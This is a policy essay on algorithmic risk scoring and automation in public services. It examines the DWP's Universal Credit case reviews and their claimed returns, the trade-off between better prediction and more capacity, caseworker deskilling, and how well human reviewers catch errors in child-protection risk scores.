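Britain's largest recent effort to find benefit errors uses simple software and many staff. Targeted Case Review checks existing claims for Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. It grew out of the pandemic, when the Department for Work and Pensions suspended some controls to pay people quickly. At the Public Accounts Committee's hearing *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025), Neil Couling, the official in charge, said that a later check of claims from that period had found puzzlingly little fraud. His analysts explained that the sampling behind the official statistics was much more detailed than that check. He asked whether staff could review claims that thoroughly on a large scale.

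A rule-based system picks most of the claims by looking for activity or circumstances that suggest a higher risk of error, and DWP adds some at random. An agent then asks the claimant for evidence, studies it and interviews the claimant by telephone. The programme started in February 2022 with seven agents. By 2024-25 it had about 6,000, including some 2,600 who worked for an outsourcing company, TP. Each completed about one review a day. The contractor's agents cannot decide entitlement, so they hand cases that need such a decision back to civil servants.

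DWP spent about £358 million on the programme up to March 2025, or £311 for each of its 1.15 million reviews. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives savings over the same period of £1,168 million if all the savings from correcting an error count in the month when an agent found it, and £581 million if prevented payments count only in the month when they would have gone out.

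| Basis | Savings | Return on each £1 spent |
|---|---|---|
| Return DWP first expected | | £7.00 |
| General government expectation for counter-fraud spending | | £3.00 |
| All savings from errors found by March 2025 | £1,168 million | £3.26 |
| Savings that had arrived by March 2025 | £581 million | £1.62 |

The larger figure is fairer to compare with the spending, because a review paid for in March 2025 can stop overpayments for months afterwards. But it is also more speculative, because about half of it is payments that DWP assumes would have gone out after March 2025.

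DWP estimates a saving by adding the past overpayments it expects to recover to the future overpayments it thinks it has prevented. Suppose a claimant has been overpaid £100 a month for ten months, and DWP expects to recover 60 percent of that, or £600. If DWP assumes the error would have continued for another year, it adds £1,200 and reports a saving of £1,800. If the claimant had been about to report a change in circumstances that would have corrected the error anyway, the true saving would be close to £600. In 2023-24 DWP changed its assumptions about recovery, duration and the indirect effects of its checks. The National Audit Office points out that, as a result, an overpayment found from 2024-25 onwards counts as a larger saving than the same overpayment found earlier.

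Claims about the programme have exceeded these figures. Peter Schofield, then DWP's most senior civil servant, told the committee in December 2025 that the programme had initially returned seven pounds for every pound spent. In a letter of correction, *Public Accounts Committee Oral Evidence Session*, Schofield (2025) wrote that this was the return DWP had expected. He had also told the MPs that spending of £300 million to £400 million a year was producing savings of £3 billion to £4 billion a year. On the more generous count, the figure for 2024-25 was £901 million.

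The share of reviews that found an error, including underpayments, fell from 32 percent in the first year to 20 percent in 2024-25, when DWP had expected 24 percent. The random sample for the official statistics found errors in 24 percent of claims, which makes targeting look worse than random selection. DWP replies that the sample counts any error above 10 pence, while its agents look for larger ones. It also says that targeting raises the rate at which it finds errors by about 12 percentage points. The sample's higher error rate and DWP's claimed gain could both be true if the official reviews are more thorough, but judging targeting requires comparing targeted and random claims that the same agents reviewed in the same way.

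Some 906,000 reviews found nothing wrong. Claimants have two weeks to send their evidence, and DWP may suspend their payments if they miss the deadline. If each claimant whose claim was correct spent four hours on the review, valued at £10 an hour, the cost would be about £36 million, a tenth of what DWP spent. That lost time alone would not make the programme poor value, but suspended payments and weeks of worry are harder to price. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), which draws on interviews with 22 claimants who had been through a review, raises significant questions about whether the process can stay fair, though so few interviews cannot show how common bad experiences are.

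The share of Universal Credit spending that DWP overpaid fell from 12.4 percent in 2023-24 to 8.5 percent in 2025-26. The reviews can't be credited with all of that fall, because DWP had also restored its pandemic-era controls and added other checks, and many claimants had moved over from older benefits. The amount overpaid rose in the latest year, from £6.4 billion to £6.7 billion, because total spending on the benefit grew so much.

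Until recently, this automation relied on rules. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that DWP was trialling a machine-learning model to help choose which claims to review. Staff will still make every decision, and Sarah Healey, who now runs the department, said DWP would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. DWP will keep some of the model's criteria secret.

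Only a month before, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and how many of those referrals officials had upheld. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That may be accurate, because a review is not formally a fraud investigation, but the reply did not mention the trial.

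The baseline will determine whether the trial looks successful. Couling told MPs in December 2025 that the rate had already risen to about 28 percent because agents now carried out full reviews and had more practice. If DWP compares the new model with the 20 percent rate of 2024-25, it will credit the software with improvements that agents had already made.

### When more capacity beats better prediction

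An agency with spare money can improve its predictions or handle more cases, whether it is looking for errors or for people in need. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) shows how to compare these options in programmes that try to reach the people with the worst outcomes, and tests the analysis on German records of long-term unemployment.

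They measure a programme by the share of the worst-off whom it reaches. The prediction-access ratio then compares two small changes:

prediction-access ratio = gain from a small increase in capacity ÷ gain from a small improvement in prediction

A ratio above one means that the extra capacity reaches more of the worst-off than the better model does. But the two changes may cost different amounts, so capacity is the better buy if the ratio is larger than the cost of the extra capacity divided by the cost of the better model.

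Suppose 10,000 people lose their jobs, and 1,000 of them, the worst-off, will be out of work for years without help. The agency can coach 1,000 people and uses a model to choose them. Of those chosen, 300 are among the worst-off, so the programme reaches 30 percent of that group. Hiring coaches for another 200 people would reach 50 more of the worst-off, raising the share to 35 percent. Improving the model without adding places would reach 20 more, raising the share to 32 percent. The ratio of the gain from more coaching to the gain from a better model is five percentage points divided by two, or 2.5.

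If the places cost £100,000 and the better model costs £60,000, the cost ratio is about 1.7 and the agency should hire coaches. It would pay £2,000 for each additional person reached this way, compared with £3,000 through the model. If the model cost £20,000, it would be the better choice. It might also be the better choice at £60,000 if it lasted three years with little upkeep, since the agency has to pay its coaches every year. Both costs in the ratio therefore have to cover the same period.

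Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo find that better prediction tends to be worth most when an agency can predict either almost nothing or almost everything. A crude model is much better than guessing, and when a model is nearly perfect, a little more accuracy removes many of its remaining mistakes. Many real systems fall somewhere in between, where adding places in a program often helps more than improving prediction. Even a perfect model can't make up for a shortage of places. If there are 200 places for 1,000 people in desperate need, 800 will go without help.

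The ratio counts the people a program reaches, whether or not it helps them. The person at greatest risk of long unemployment may have problems that a coach cannot solve, while someone at moderate risk may need only a little advice to find work. A government might still serve the worst-off first because it thinks they have the strongest claim, but it should know that it is making that choice.

Moon and Guha add a complication about how people competing for help experience scarcity. In the earlier example, a city has 20 homeless people at high risk, 30 at middle risk and 50 at low risk. These people can be divided into two groups of 50. The first group has 16 high-risk and 14 middle-risk people, and the second has four high-risk and 16 middle-risk people. With 50 places and strict ranking, 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second get housing. With only ten places, 16 percent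 of the first group and 4 percent of the second do.

The gap between the two groups' chances has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 12, so by that measure the city has become more equal. But the first group's chance used to be one and a half times the second group's and is now four times as high, so by ratio the city has become much less equal. An agency that reports only the gap could claim progress even though the second group's chances have fallen sharply.

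Strict ranking also sets people against one another, because each new person in a high-risk category takes a place from somebody at the cut-off. Newcomers at the bottom of the ranking do not affect the chances of those above them. Under fixed shares, a newcomer mainly reduces the chances of people in the same category. Moon and Guha conclude that governments should not treat efficient ranking as a way of "doing more with less". Their model is deliberately simple, and they do not claim that fixed shares are better overall, since fixed shares can give a place to someone at low risk while someone at high risk goes without.

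### Where prediction has helped

Prediction is easier to justify where a flag leads to help and acting on a false one does little harm. DWP runs Britain's Child Maintenance Service, which arranges payments between separated parents. Its machine-learning model estimates which payments are likely to break down, so that caseworkers can step in before a family goes without the money. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, published in October 2026, reports DWP's estimates that the project keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears and has saved staff time equal to 49 full-time employees.

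Both figures are meaningful, though they are DWP's own estimates. If an employee costs £40,000 a year, the time saved is worth about £2 million annually. A parent whose case the model wrongly flags may get an unnecessary phone call, which is a far smaller burden than a demand for two weeks' worth of paperwork. But the time saved only saves money if the department employs fewer people or gives them other useful work. A net figure would also have to subtract the model's cost.

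Togo offers an older example with better evidence. In 2020 its government wanted to send emergency cash to poor people but had no register of who they were. Working with researchers and the charity GiveDirectly, it trained a model to estimate people's living standards from their mobile-phone records, and sent money by phone to those with the lowest estimates in the country's poorest areas. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) found that this method wrongly left out 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the alternatives the government was considering, which chose recipients by where they lived. It wrongly left out 9 to 35 percent more than a complete register of household circumstances would have, but no such register existed, and Togo could not wait for one during a pandemic.

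In a later randomised trial, the researchers surveyed people who had received the money and people who had not, and found that the payments had improved recipients' food security and mental health. They could not detect these improvements from phone records. Phone data had been good enough to help find poor people in an emergency, but it could not replace surveys for measuring the aid's effects.

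### A test that would settle the question

DWP does not judge its counter-fraud work by return on investment, arguing that spending in one year can produce savings over many. Its headline commitment of £14.6 billion by 2030-31 is a gross figure. In February 2026, MPs asked the department how it would measure cost-effectiveness and return on investment for its next £3.5 billion of counter-fraud funding, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026). Civil Service World's *DWP rejects call for ‘more ambitious’ fraud and error reduction target* reported that DWP has since told them it is still working with the National Audit Office to agree what a cost-effective set of controls would look like.

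An agency could test whether a new model improves its choice of claims to review by randomly dividing claims into three groups. It would choose which to review by lottery in the first group, by the existing rules in the second and by the model in the third. The same staff would review claims from all three groups without knowing how each claim was selected. DWP already does part of this with its model for benefit advances, mixing in control cases and hiding the risk scores from caseworkers. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much, if at all, the model improves on the rules, and comparing both with the first would show how much targeting improves on random selection.

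This need not be expensive. The agency needs about 1,700 reviews in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20 and 24 percent at the usual level of statistical significance. Targeted Case Review completes more than 3,500 reviews per working day. Measuring the savings would take a larger sample, because amounts of money vary much more than yes-or-no results, but a programme of that size could collect one in a few weeks.

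A fourth group of claims would go unreviewed for a year. Staff would then use the evidence to work out when each overpayment began and whether it stopped without intervention. This would let the agency measure how long errors last instead of relying on an assumption, and nobody would knowingly leave an error in place. This may be the most valuable part of the exercise, because that assumption accounts for so much of the claimed savings.

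For every group, the agency would record staff hours, software costs, suspensions, appeals and reversals. It would also survey a sample of claimants about the time they spent and the money they went without. It would count corrected underpayments as successes, and it would check whether people who dropped out of the programme had still been eligible, so that it did not mistake a loss like Indiana's for a saving.

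Some effects appear only when a whole office changes how it works. To measure these, the agency should draw lots to decide which offices switch first, and give some of the others the same money to spend on extra staff. This would compare the software with the most obvious alternative use of the budget. An American child protection trial, which found health gains for children, showed that such tests are possible even for sensitive decisions. The agency should follow claimants for several years, because Indiana's Medicaid rolls had still not recovered after the software was gone. It should also publish beforehand what result would make it switch the system off.

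## Whether caseworkers keep their skills

When an agency automates part of its work, its caseworkers may, after a few years, lose the skills they learned and maintained by doing that work. This loss is called deskilling, and savings figures don't capture it. Deskilling weakens oversight because caseworkers who no longer know how to decide a claim will struggle to recognise a wrong decision, and they can't run the programme by hand if the agency has to switch the software off.

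### How practice disappears

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account, is about people who control industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators with the rest, which often meant watching the machine and taking over when something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that watching does not maintain the skills needed to take over. People quickly recall only the knowledge they use often, and they gain it by acting and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation because something is probably already wrong.

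The damage can take years to appear. The first people to monitor an automated plant had once run it by hand, so the plant relied on skills that nobody could expect their successors to have.

Something similar could happen in a benefits office. If a rule-based system takes over the routine claims, caseworkers see fewer claims from start to finish, and recruits never handle the simple ones on which their older colleagues learned the rules. The remaining claims are the difficult ones, which demand the most skill. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that a computer decided 77 percent of Dutch child benefit cases in 2014. Civil servants decided the rest, which the system had flagged as possible fraud or which had an international element and too little data.

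Suppose ten caseworkers handle 1,000 claims a month. Of these, 800 are routine and take half an hour each, and 200 are difficult and take two and a half hours each. The total is 900 hours of work. If software takes all the routine claims, 500 hours remain, and the agency can manage with six caseworkers. Each of them now decides about 33 difficult claims a month instead of 20.

On these numbers, experienced staff get more practice at difficult work, as supporters of automation predict. But a new caseworker who would once have decided 80 routine claims a month now decides none. If people need practice on simple claims before they can handle difficult ones, the office will run short of competent staff as the six retire. It may avoid this shortage if a good teacher can start recruits on difficult claims. Bainbridge argued that taking away the easy parts of a job could make the hard parts harder,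 but she based this on control rooms and cockpits.

When a predictive model scores every case, caseworkers still open each file, but they see the score before making up their minds. They may therefore lose the habit of forming their own judgments.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed the work of officials who awarded Dutch student grants. These officials once judged each applicant's talent and need, and some rang the student or the dean to ask about progress. The agency installed its first computers in the mid-1960s to store records and print decisions. As the agency used them for more tasks, it had to write formal rules for judgments that officials had made case by case. Eventually, officials spent their time entering data, and the people who designed the software made most of the choices. Bovens and Zouridis call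 the result a system-level bureaucracy.

Some of the judgment that disappeared was not worth keeping. Officials decided that a young woman needed a smaller grant than a man because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that he could pay for his own education. So a loss of discretion does not prove that decisions got worse. Zouridis and colleagues analyze only large agencies that make decisions in bulk, and they make no claims about social work. Their analysis may therefore not apply to child protection, where the main attempt to measure deskilling was made.

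### Lost, exchanged or forbidden

Five years after an agency automates income calculations, a caseworker who used to work out self-employed people's incomes from receipts may have forgotten how. She may have lost that skill but gained another, such as tracing faults in the data that feed the software. Or she may still have the skill but be forbidden to use it, because the agency accepts only the system's figure.

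People can call any of these deskilling, but they affect the agency very differently if the software fails. A caseworker who still had the skill could start work the next morning, while one who had forgotten it would need retraining, and there might be nobody left to train her.

Caseworkers can be barred from using a skill they still have, as happened in Ontario's welfare offices. The province introduced case-management software to curb what it saw as over-generosity, and caseworkers lost their standing as the legal decision-makers. They responded with complicated work-arounds that won back much of their discretion, according to research by Raso that Carney describes in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's book. They would have had little reason to do this if they had lost the skill of judging a claim. Caseworkers who are barred from using a skill for a long time can still lose it through lack of practice.

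Staff can also give up their old work without learning to do the new work properly. *Front-Line Public Servants' Values and Perceptions of Process Automation in Administrative Decision-Making* (Huynh, 2025), a master's thesis, reviews studies of Swedish public bodies that use software to do clerks' repetitive computer tasks. Managers tended to plan too late for monitoring the software, so this work came as a surprise to staff who lacked the skills for it.

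Huynh also interviewed officials, mostly in Estonia and Denmark. Officials who decide benefits generally welcomed automation, since much of their work follows fixed criteria such as income or residence. Those who provide social services were sceptical of further automation, partly because they feared losing their professional discretion. The interviews show what officials value and expect, but not whether anyone has become worse at the job, which officials may not notice in themselves.

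### A fall in substantiated cases

Wu (2025), in *Routinized Deference*, tried to measure the effect of predictive models on child protection across the United States. The models score reports of abuse or neglect to help agencies choose which ones to investigate. The study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

Wu used case records from the National Child Abuse and Neglect Data System for 2010 to 2023. Counties adopted the tools at different times, so Wu could compare the change in adopting counties with the change elsewhere, much as economists did with Indiana's counties.

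Wu used a "stacked" version of this method, making a separate comparison for each wave of adopters and then combining the results. This avoids using counties that already have a tool as the benchmark for those that adopt one later. The estimates are sound only if the adopting counties would have changed in parallel with the rest had they not adopted a tool.

After the tool was adopted, the share of investigations that led to an official finding of maltreatment fell by about 15 percent, which would be a drop from 20 in every 100 investigations to 17. Investigations took 7.36 days (about 14 percent) longer, and their number did not rise. The rate of findings fell only for referrals from professionals, such as teachers and doctors, which lead to a finding more often than those from relatives and neighbours. Rates for white and non-white children fell in parallel.

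Wu concludes that the tools eroded the agencies' analytical capacity. Wu's explanation, which the paper calls routinized deference, is that staff under time pressure accept the tool's recommendation by default, and their work shifts from analysing cases to verifying outputs and handling exceptions.

Substantiation rates are a weak measure of analytical skill because they depend on which cases an agency investigates as well as on how well investigators do their work. A higher rate doesn't always mean better work, since an investigator lowers it by correctly clearing a family and raises it by carelessly believing every allegation. The screener who uses the tool may also not be the investigator who makes the finding.

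The tools may also predict something other than whether an allegation will be substantiated. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) uses a tool to estimate the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report. A family with a long history of trouble might get a high score even if the latest allegation is hard to prove.

A change in which cases screeners choose could produce Wu's main results even if investigators lost no skill. Suppose a hypothetical county investigates 600 referrals from professionals and 400 from other sources each year, and substantiates 150 of the first group and 50 of the second. After the county adopts a tool, screeners drop 100 professional referrals of a type that investigators substantiate 40 percent of the time. They replace them with 100 other professional referrals, about families with long histories but little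 current evidence, and investigators substantiate 10 percent of those.

The county now substantiates 170 cases instead of 200, a fall of 15 percent. It conducts the same number of investigations, and the entire fall is among professional referrals. Cases with thin evidence may well take longer. The swap could be a terrible mistake or a sensible choice, depending on what happens to the children, but the investigators are as skilled as they were before.

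Other changes may have come at the same time as the tools. A county might adopt a tool after a child's death or during a staff shortage, and either could alter investigations by itself. It might also raise its standard of evidence or start offering families help without a formal finding. The pandemic kept children away from teachers for part of the period, and if adopting counties closed their schools for longer than others, the effects of the closures could be mistaken for effects of the tool.

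Staff turnover could also affect decisions. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to send a referral for investigation, even at the same risk score. A county that lost its senior screeners around the time it adopted a tool would probably have investigated different cases even without the tool.

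There is also evidence that caseworkers do not defer to scores. *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine Generated Risk Scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that caseworkers in Douglas County were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked information about the context. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), a randomised evaluation in Northampton County, found that giving supervisors a score led to more services for the highest-risk children and fewer later reports of maltreatment. Single counties can differ from the national pattern, so neither result refutes Wu.

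Even if Wu is right about deference, staff who defer may still have the skill and just not be using it. Wu's case would be stronger if experts reread a sample of files from before and after adoption, without knowing which were which, and found that investigators had begun to miss maltreatment they used to catch.

### What researchers have seen in offices

*AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025), a report for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, argues that AI can devalue public workers' skills, make their jobs more stressful and lead to worse decisions. It draws on local news, scholarly articles, government documents and private meetings.

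One of Shorey's examples is Indiana's automated welfare system, which sharply cut enrolment. Shorey relies on Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes newly hired call-centre workers too inexperienced to evaluate the complex calls they received. Denials rose by 50 percent. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left.

Indiana's welfare offices could lose skill even if no caseworker forgot anything, because experienced people left and the state gave the work to newcomers. Shorey's examples show that such harm can happen but not how common it is, since nobody tested the workers or chose the examples at random. The report also describes how understaffing drives people out and creates more vacancies, and how some officials turn to technology because they cannot fill posts. An agency like that may have been losing skill before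 it adopted any software.

The European evidence covers more countries in less detail. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a brief from a three-year research project in eight countries, reports that many caseworkers are losing knowledge of their own field. The researchers studied how agencies introduced automated systems and held workshops with caseworkers and people affected by the systems. This approach can uncover effects that nobody thought to measure, but the brief does not give the number of caseworkers affected. It also groups fixed decision trees with risk scores and language models, so readers cannot trace the loss to one kind of system. The brief mentions new tasks and changing skill requirements too, which suggests that new skills are replacing some of the lost knowledge.

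For language models, the evidence is more indirect. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed in its care system so long. They used a version of Llama 3.1 small enough to run on local computers, so that confidential records stayed on those machines. With it, they classified 6,031 case notes from 100 cases by whether each showed progress on a task in the family's plan. One researcher labelled the same notes by hand and asked two colleagues from the agency about the ambiguous ones.

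Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two labellers, is zero if they agree only as often as chance would produce and one if they always agree. Kappa was 0.60 for the shortest cases, but 0.40 and 0.47 for the two groups with the longest cases. Some of the model's errors came from missing local knowledge, such as what a hospital's acronym stood for. Other notes were difficult for people too. In one case, the plan called for separated parents to work with a family mediator, but the caseworker had reluctantly ended up mediating between them, and the team had to discuss whether that counted as progress.

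The study tested a model on past records, so it cannot show whether caseworkers who used one would lose skill. A larger model might have done better. Still, the results fit the first part of Bainbridge's argument. If an agency relied on a tool that handled short, simple cases well and long ones badly, its staff would be left with the work that takes the most training.

### When software makes up for lost staff

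Defenders of automation can reply that some agencies would have lost their skills anyway. According to Carney's account of early computer systems at Australia's benefits agency, staff cuts caused the loss of skill and the software limited the harm. If this is right, a researcher who compared the staff before and after computers arrived would wrongly blame the computers for the loss.

Carney makes this point briefly and gives no error rates for the period. It is plausible for routine calculations, which a program with correct rules will get right whichever caseworker uses it. But caseworkers can lose the ability to make decisions unaided even while the decisions stay accurate. Claimants may not suffer from that as long as the software is right. When it is wrong, the agency needs staff who can recognize the error, as Arkansas discovered when its officials could not explain their own care algorithm.

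According to Carney's chapter, the Australian agency's debt calculations were print-outs full of acronyms, and hurried officials often had too little time to detect the less obvious errors, including typing mistakes. Software that keeps most decisions acceptable may also make it easier for a government to justify further staff cuts.

### Testing staff without the software

None of these studies tested how well caseworkers decide claims without a system's help both before and after their agency adopts it. An agency could run such a test with old files. Before adopting the software, it would ask caseworkers to decide perhaps 20 claims, some routine and some difficult, on which a panel of experts had agreed. It would repeat the test one year and three years after adoption, again without the software, using new files of similar difficulty. Caseworkers in offices that had not yet adopted the software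 would take the same tests.

Suppose accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent in the offices with the software and from 80 to 78 percent in the others. If the offices were otherwise comparable, the software would account for about eight percentage points of the fall. The agency should also look separately at the scores of caseworkers who stayed throughout. If those scores had hardly changed, most of the loss would have come from experienced people leaving and recruits never learning the work.

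Two additions to the test would help the agency tell whether caseworkers have lost a skill, exchanged it for another, or been forbidden to use it. The agency could ask staff to find faults planted in the software's output, which would show whether they had learned to monitor it. It could also compare each caseworker's test answers with her decisions on live claims. A caseworker who decides correctly in the test but approves similar mistakes on live claims still has the skill, and the agency should look at her workload and authority before sending her for retraining.

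Bainbridge suggested letting operators run a plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A benefits agency could similarly send a random 5 percent of routine claims to caseworkers and hide the software's answer until they had decided.

In the office with 800 routine claims a month, that would mean 40 claims and 20 hours of work, which the six remaining caseworkers could fit into their current hours. A recruit who took all 40 would get half the routine practice that caseworkers had before automation. The agency would also have a regular record of how well she decides claims without the software.

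## Whether staff reviewing a system's output catch its errors

A caseworker may know how to decide a claim and still approve a wrong recommendation. She may never open the file, or she may miss the mistake, or she may see it and decide that it is safer to leave the result alone. To correct an error, she has to examine the case, spot what is wrong and override the system. The chance of a correction is the product of the chances at each step:

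chance of correction = chance of examining the case × chance of spotting an error in a case examined × chance of overriding an error once spotted

Suppose a system makes 1,000 faulty recommendations, and reviewers properly examine 70 percent of them (700), spot the error in 50 percent of those (350), and override the system in 60 percent of those (210). The other 790 faulty recommendations stand. Even if reviewers managed 90 percent at every step, 271 would stand.

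### What each step requires

Examining cases takes time, and managers often cannot tell whether staff have done it. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, screeners decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Before the county introduced a risk score in 2016, it expected screeners to read each family's records but had no way to confirm that they did, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Ordering staff to open every file may achieve nothing if they get no extra hours. In the invented example, they would examine all 1,000 cases but more hastily. If their chance of spotting an error fell from 50 to 35 percent, they would still correct only 210 errors.

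Reviewers can examine only what reaches them. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem, such as a wrong claim, because the system did not flag it.

A reviewer usually needs information from outside the system to spot an error. If she sees only a score and the records behind it, she may not realise that one of the records belongs to somebody else. She also needs to find out later whether she was right. Allegheny's screeners never learned what happened to the families they had investigated or turned away, so they had little chance to improve.

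When a caseworker suspects an error, whether she overrides the system depends on her authority and on the consequences for her. If she can accept a recommendation with one click but needs a written explanation and a supervisor's signature to reject it, a daily quota gives her a reason to let a doubtful result stand. She may also expect more blame for a mistake she made against the system's advice than for one she made by following it.

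Reviewers can also override recommendations that were right. Suppose the same system made 9,000 correct recommendations and reviewers wrongly overrode 3 percent of them. They would add 270 errors while correcting 210, so the agency would end up with 1,060 wrong decisions instead of 1,000. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a study of child protection, notes that several studies of other kinds of decision have found that people made decisions worse by overriding predictions.

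### A trial with and without a score

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. It covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports of abuse or neglect. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed the new reports and decided which families to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child.

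A predictive model produced the score by estimating the child's risk of being removed from home within two years. The model relied mainly on the family's history with the agency and did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Teams could ignore the score without consequences, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

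Children in the group with the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the score had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, and that result just met the cutoff.

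Teams with the score investigated no more families than teams without it, and did not shift their attention to the children with the highest scores. They still seem to have made better choices about whom to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent in the group without the score. The children whom teams with the score decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

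When the score was available, the teams' notes more often mentioned siblings, custody arrangements and whether a problem was new. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the team had written that something was unclear. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history and left the team more attention for the new report, which may explain the gains.

This trial tested help with a decision, which Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban distinguish from a simpler form of oversight in which a person approves or rejects the system's recommended decision. The trial's closest evidence on catching errors concerns children who scored 20, the maximum, but whom the team chose not to investigate. These children later came to far more harm than average when teams could not see the score, but only slightly more when teams could. Teams that saw the top score and disagreed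 with it therefore seem to have had good reasons, although this comparison also falls just short of the 5 percent standard.

### Comparing people with a tool that never decided alone

Grimon and Mills also estimate that people with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They could not test this directly because state law requires investigating some allegations whatever the score. They based the estimate on the group in which the researchers knew the children's scores but the teams did not.

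Imagine 100 such children, of whom the teams investigated 30. If the tool had decided, it would have investigated the 30 with the highest scores. Suppose ten children are on both lists:

| | Tool would investigate | Tool would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | 10 | 20 |
| Team did not investigate | 20 | 50 |

For 60 of these children, the team and the tool agree, so hospital records show what would have happened under the tool. The other 40 require assumptions. Grimon and Mills assume that the 20 children whom only the team investigated would have been no worse off without an investigation, which favours the tool. For the 20 whom only the tool would have investigated, they subtract an assumed benefit from the actual harm, without going below the level for a child with no relevant hospital visits. They repeat the calculation with assumed benefits from small to very large.

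The calculation favours the tool, so its result is a best case, and the tool would probably have done worse in practice. Teams that had the score did better than this best case for any realistic benefit, but by so little that the difference could be chance. The evidence that people with the tool beat the tool alone is therefore suggestive, and it depends on the assumption that every extra investigation would have helped equally. Grimon and Mills have stronger evidence that the tool alone would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children, because this finding requires only the scores, not a guess about benefits.

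### Smaller effects elsewhere

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a similar model in a large county in the western United States. After the county introduced it in December 2021, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not afternoon ones because of a technical limitation. Haim and Vaithianathan found that access to the score modestly reduced investigations of lower-risk families and did not increase investigations of higher-risk ones. The effects faded over time, even though teams appeared to consult the tool more often. Staff may have already learned what they could from the score, or they may have learned to look at it and then decide as they had before.

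Haim and Vaithianathan's study began with about 130,000 records, each for one child in one report, but its main estimates use only 6,845. They describe their method as comparing the gap between morning and afternoon decisions before and after the tool was introduced, yet they explain in their discussion of limitations that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. The study therefore compares only mornings with afternoons, which also differed in other ways, including who had reported the families.

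The direction of the effect depends on which records the analysis includes. Across some 12,000 records from after the launch, the tool was associated with more investigations (morning teams investigated 48 percent of cases and afternoon teams 37 percent), but in the smaller sample it was associated with fewer. These results are weak evidence for any particular effect, though they give no sign that staff let the tool make the decisions.

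Haim and Vaithianathan also report that the scores predicted later removals from home better than the staff's decisions did. This need not conflict with the Colorado trial, where Grimon and Mills judged decisions by hospital records rather than removals. The developers trained the model to predict removals, while a screener has to judge whether the new allegation meets the legal standard for an investigation, and the model has no data on that allegation.

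Vaithianathan has a stake in these results because she helps develop such tools. She and her colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand built the model in the Colorado trial, and she co-wrote the Allegheny study with Rittenhouse. Grimon and Mills did not build the model, but their trial is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan co-leads, and her centre supplied the scores and the random assignments. Grimon and Mills registered the trial in advance and measured harm with hospital records that the developers did not have, which limited how far these ties could have influenced the main findings.

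Vaithianathan's centre helped develop the tool used in Douglas County, Colorado, but Eiermann and colleagues, who studied its use there, had no part in its development. They obtained transcripts of 41 team meetings about 207 reports, some of which came with a score. They found only two cases in which a high score changed the team's decision, and no statistical link between scores and decisions. Caseworkers called mid-range scores "useless" because they did not favour either decision.

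When a score agreed with the team's view, the caseworkers noted this and moved on. The researchers never saw anyone question such a score, so nobody would have noticed a mistake that the team and the tool shared. When the two disagreed, caseworkers usually looked for reasons the tool was wrong. In one neglect case with a score of 19, a caseworker argued that the boy did get soap, even if in small pieces, and had made it home from school. The team did not investigate. The transcripts do not show whether the team was right, so they are better evidence that caseworkers resist scores than that they resist the wrong scores.

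The timing of the score may help explain why Douglas County looks so different from the Colorado trial. The trial team saw the score before deliberating, while caseworkers in Douglas County discussed the report first and looked up the score at the end, too late for it to affect what they paid attention to. High scores did not lead to more investigations in either county, so a researcher who counted only how often decisions matched scores might have concluded that the tool was useless in both. The Douglas transcripts could not have shown an improvement in children's health.

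### The case against relying on reviewers

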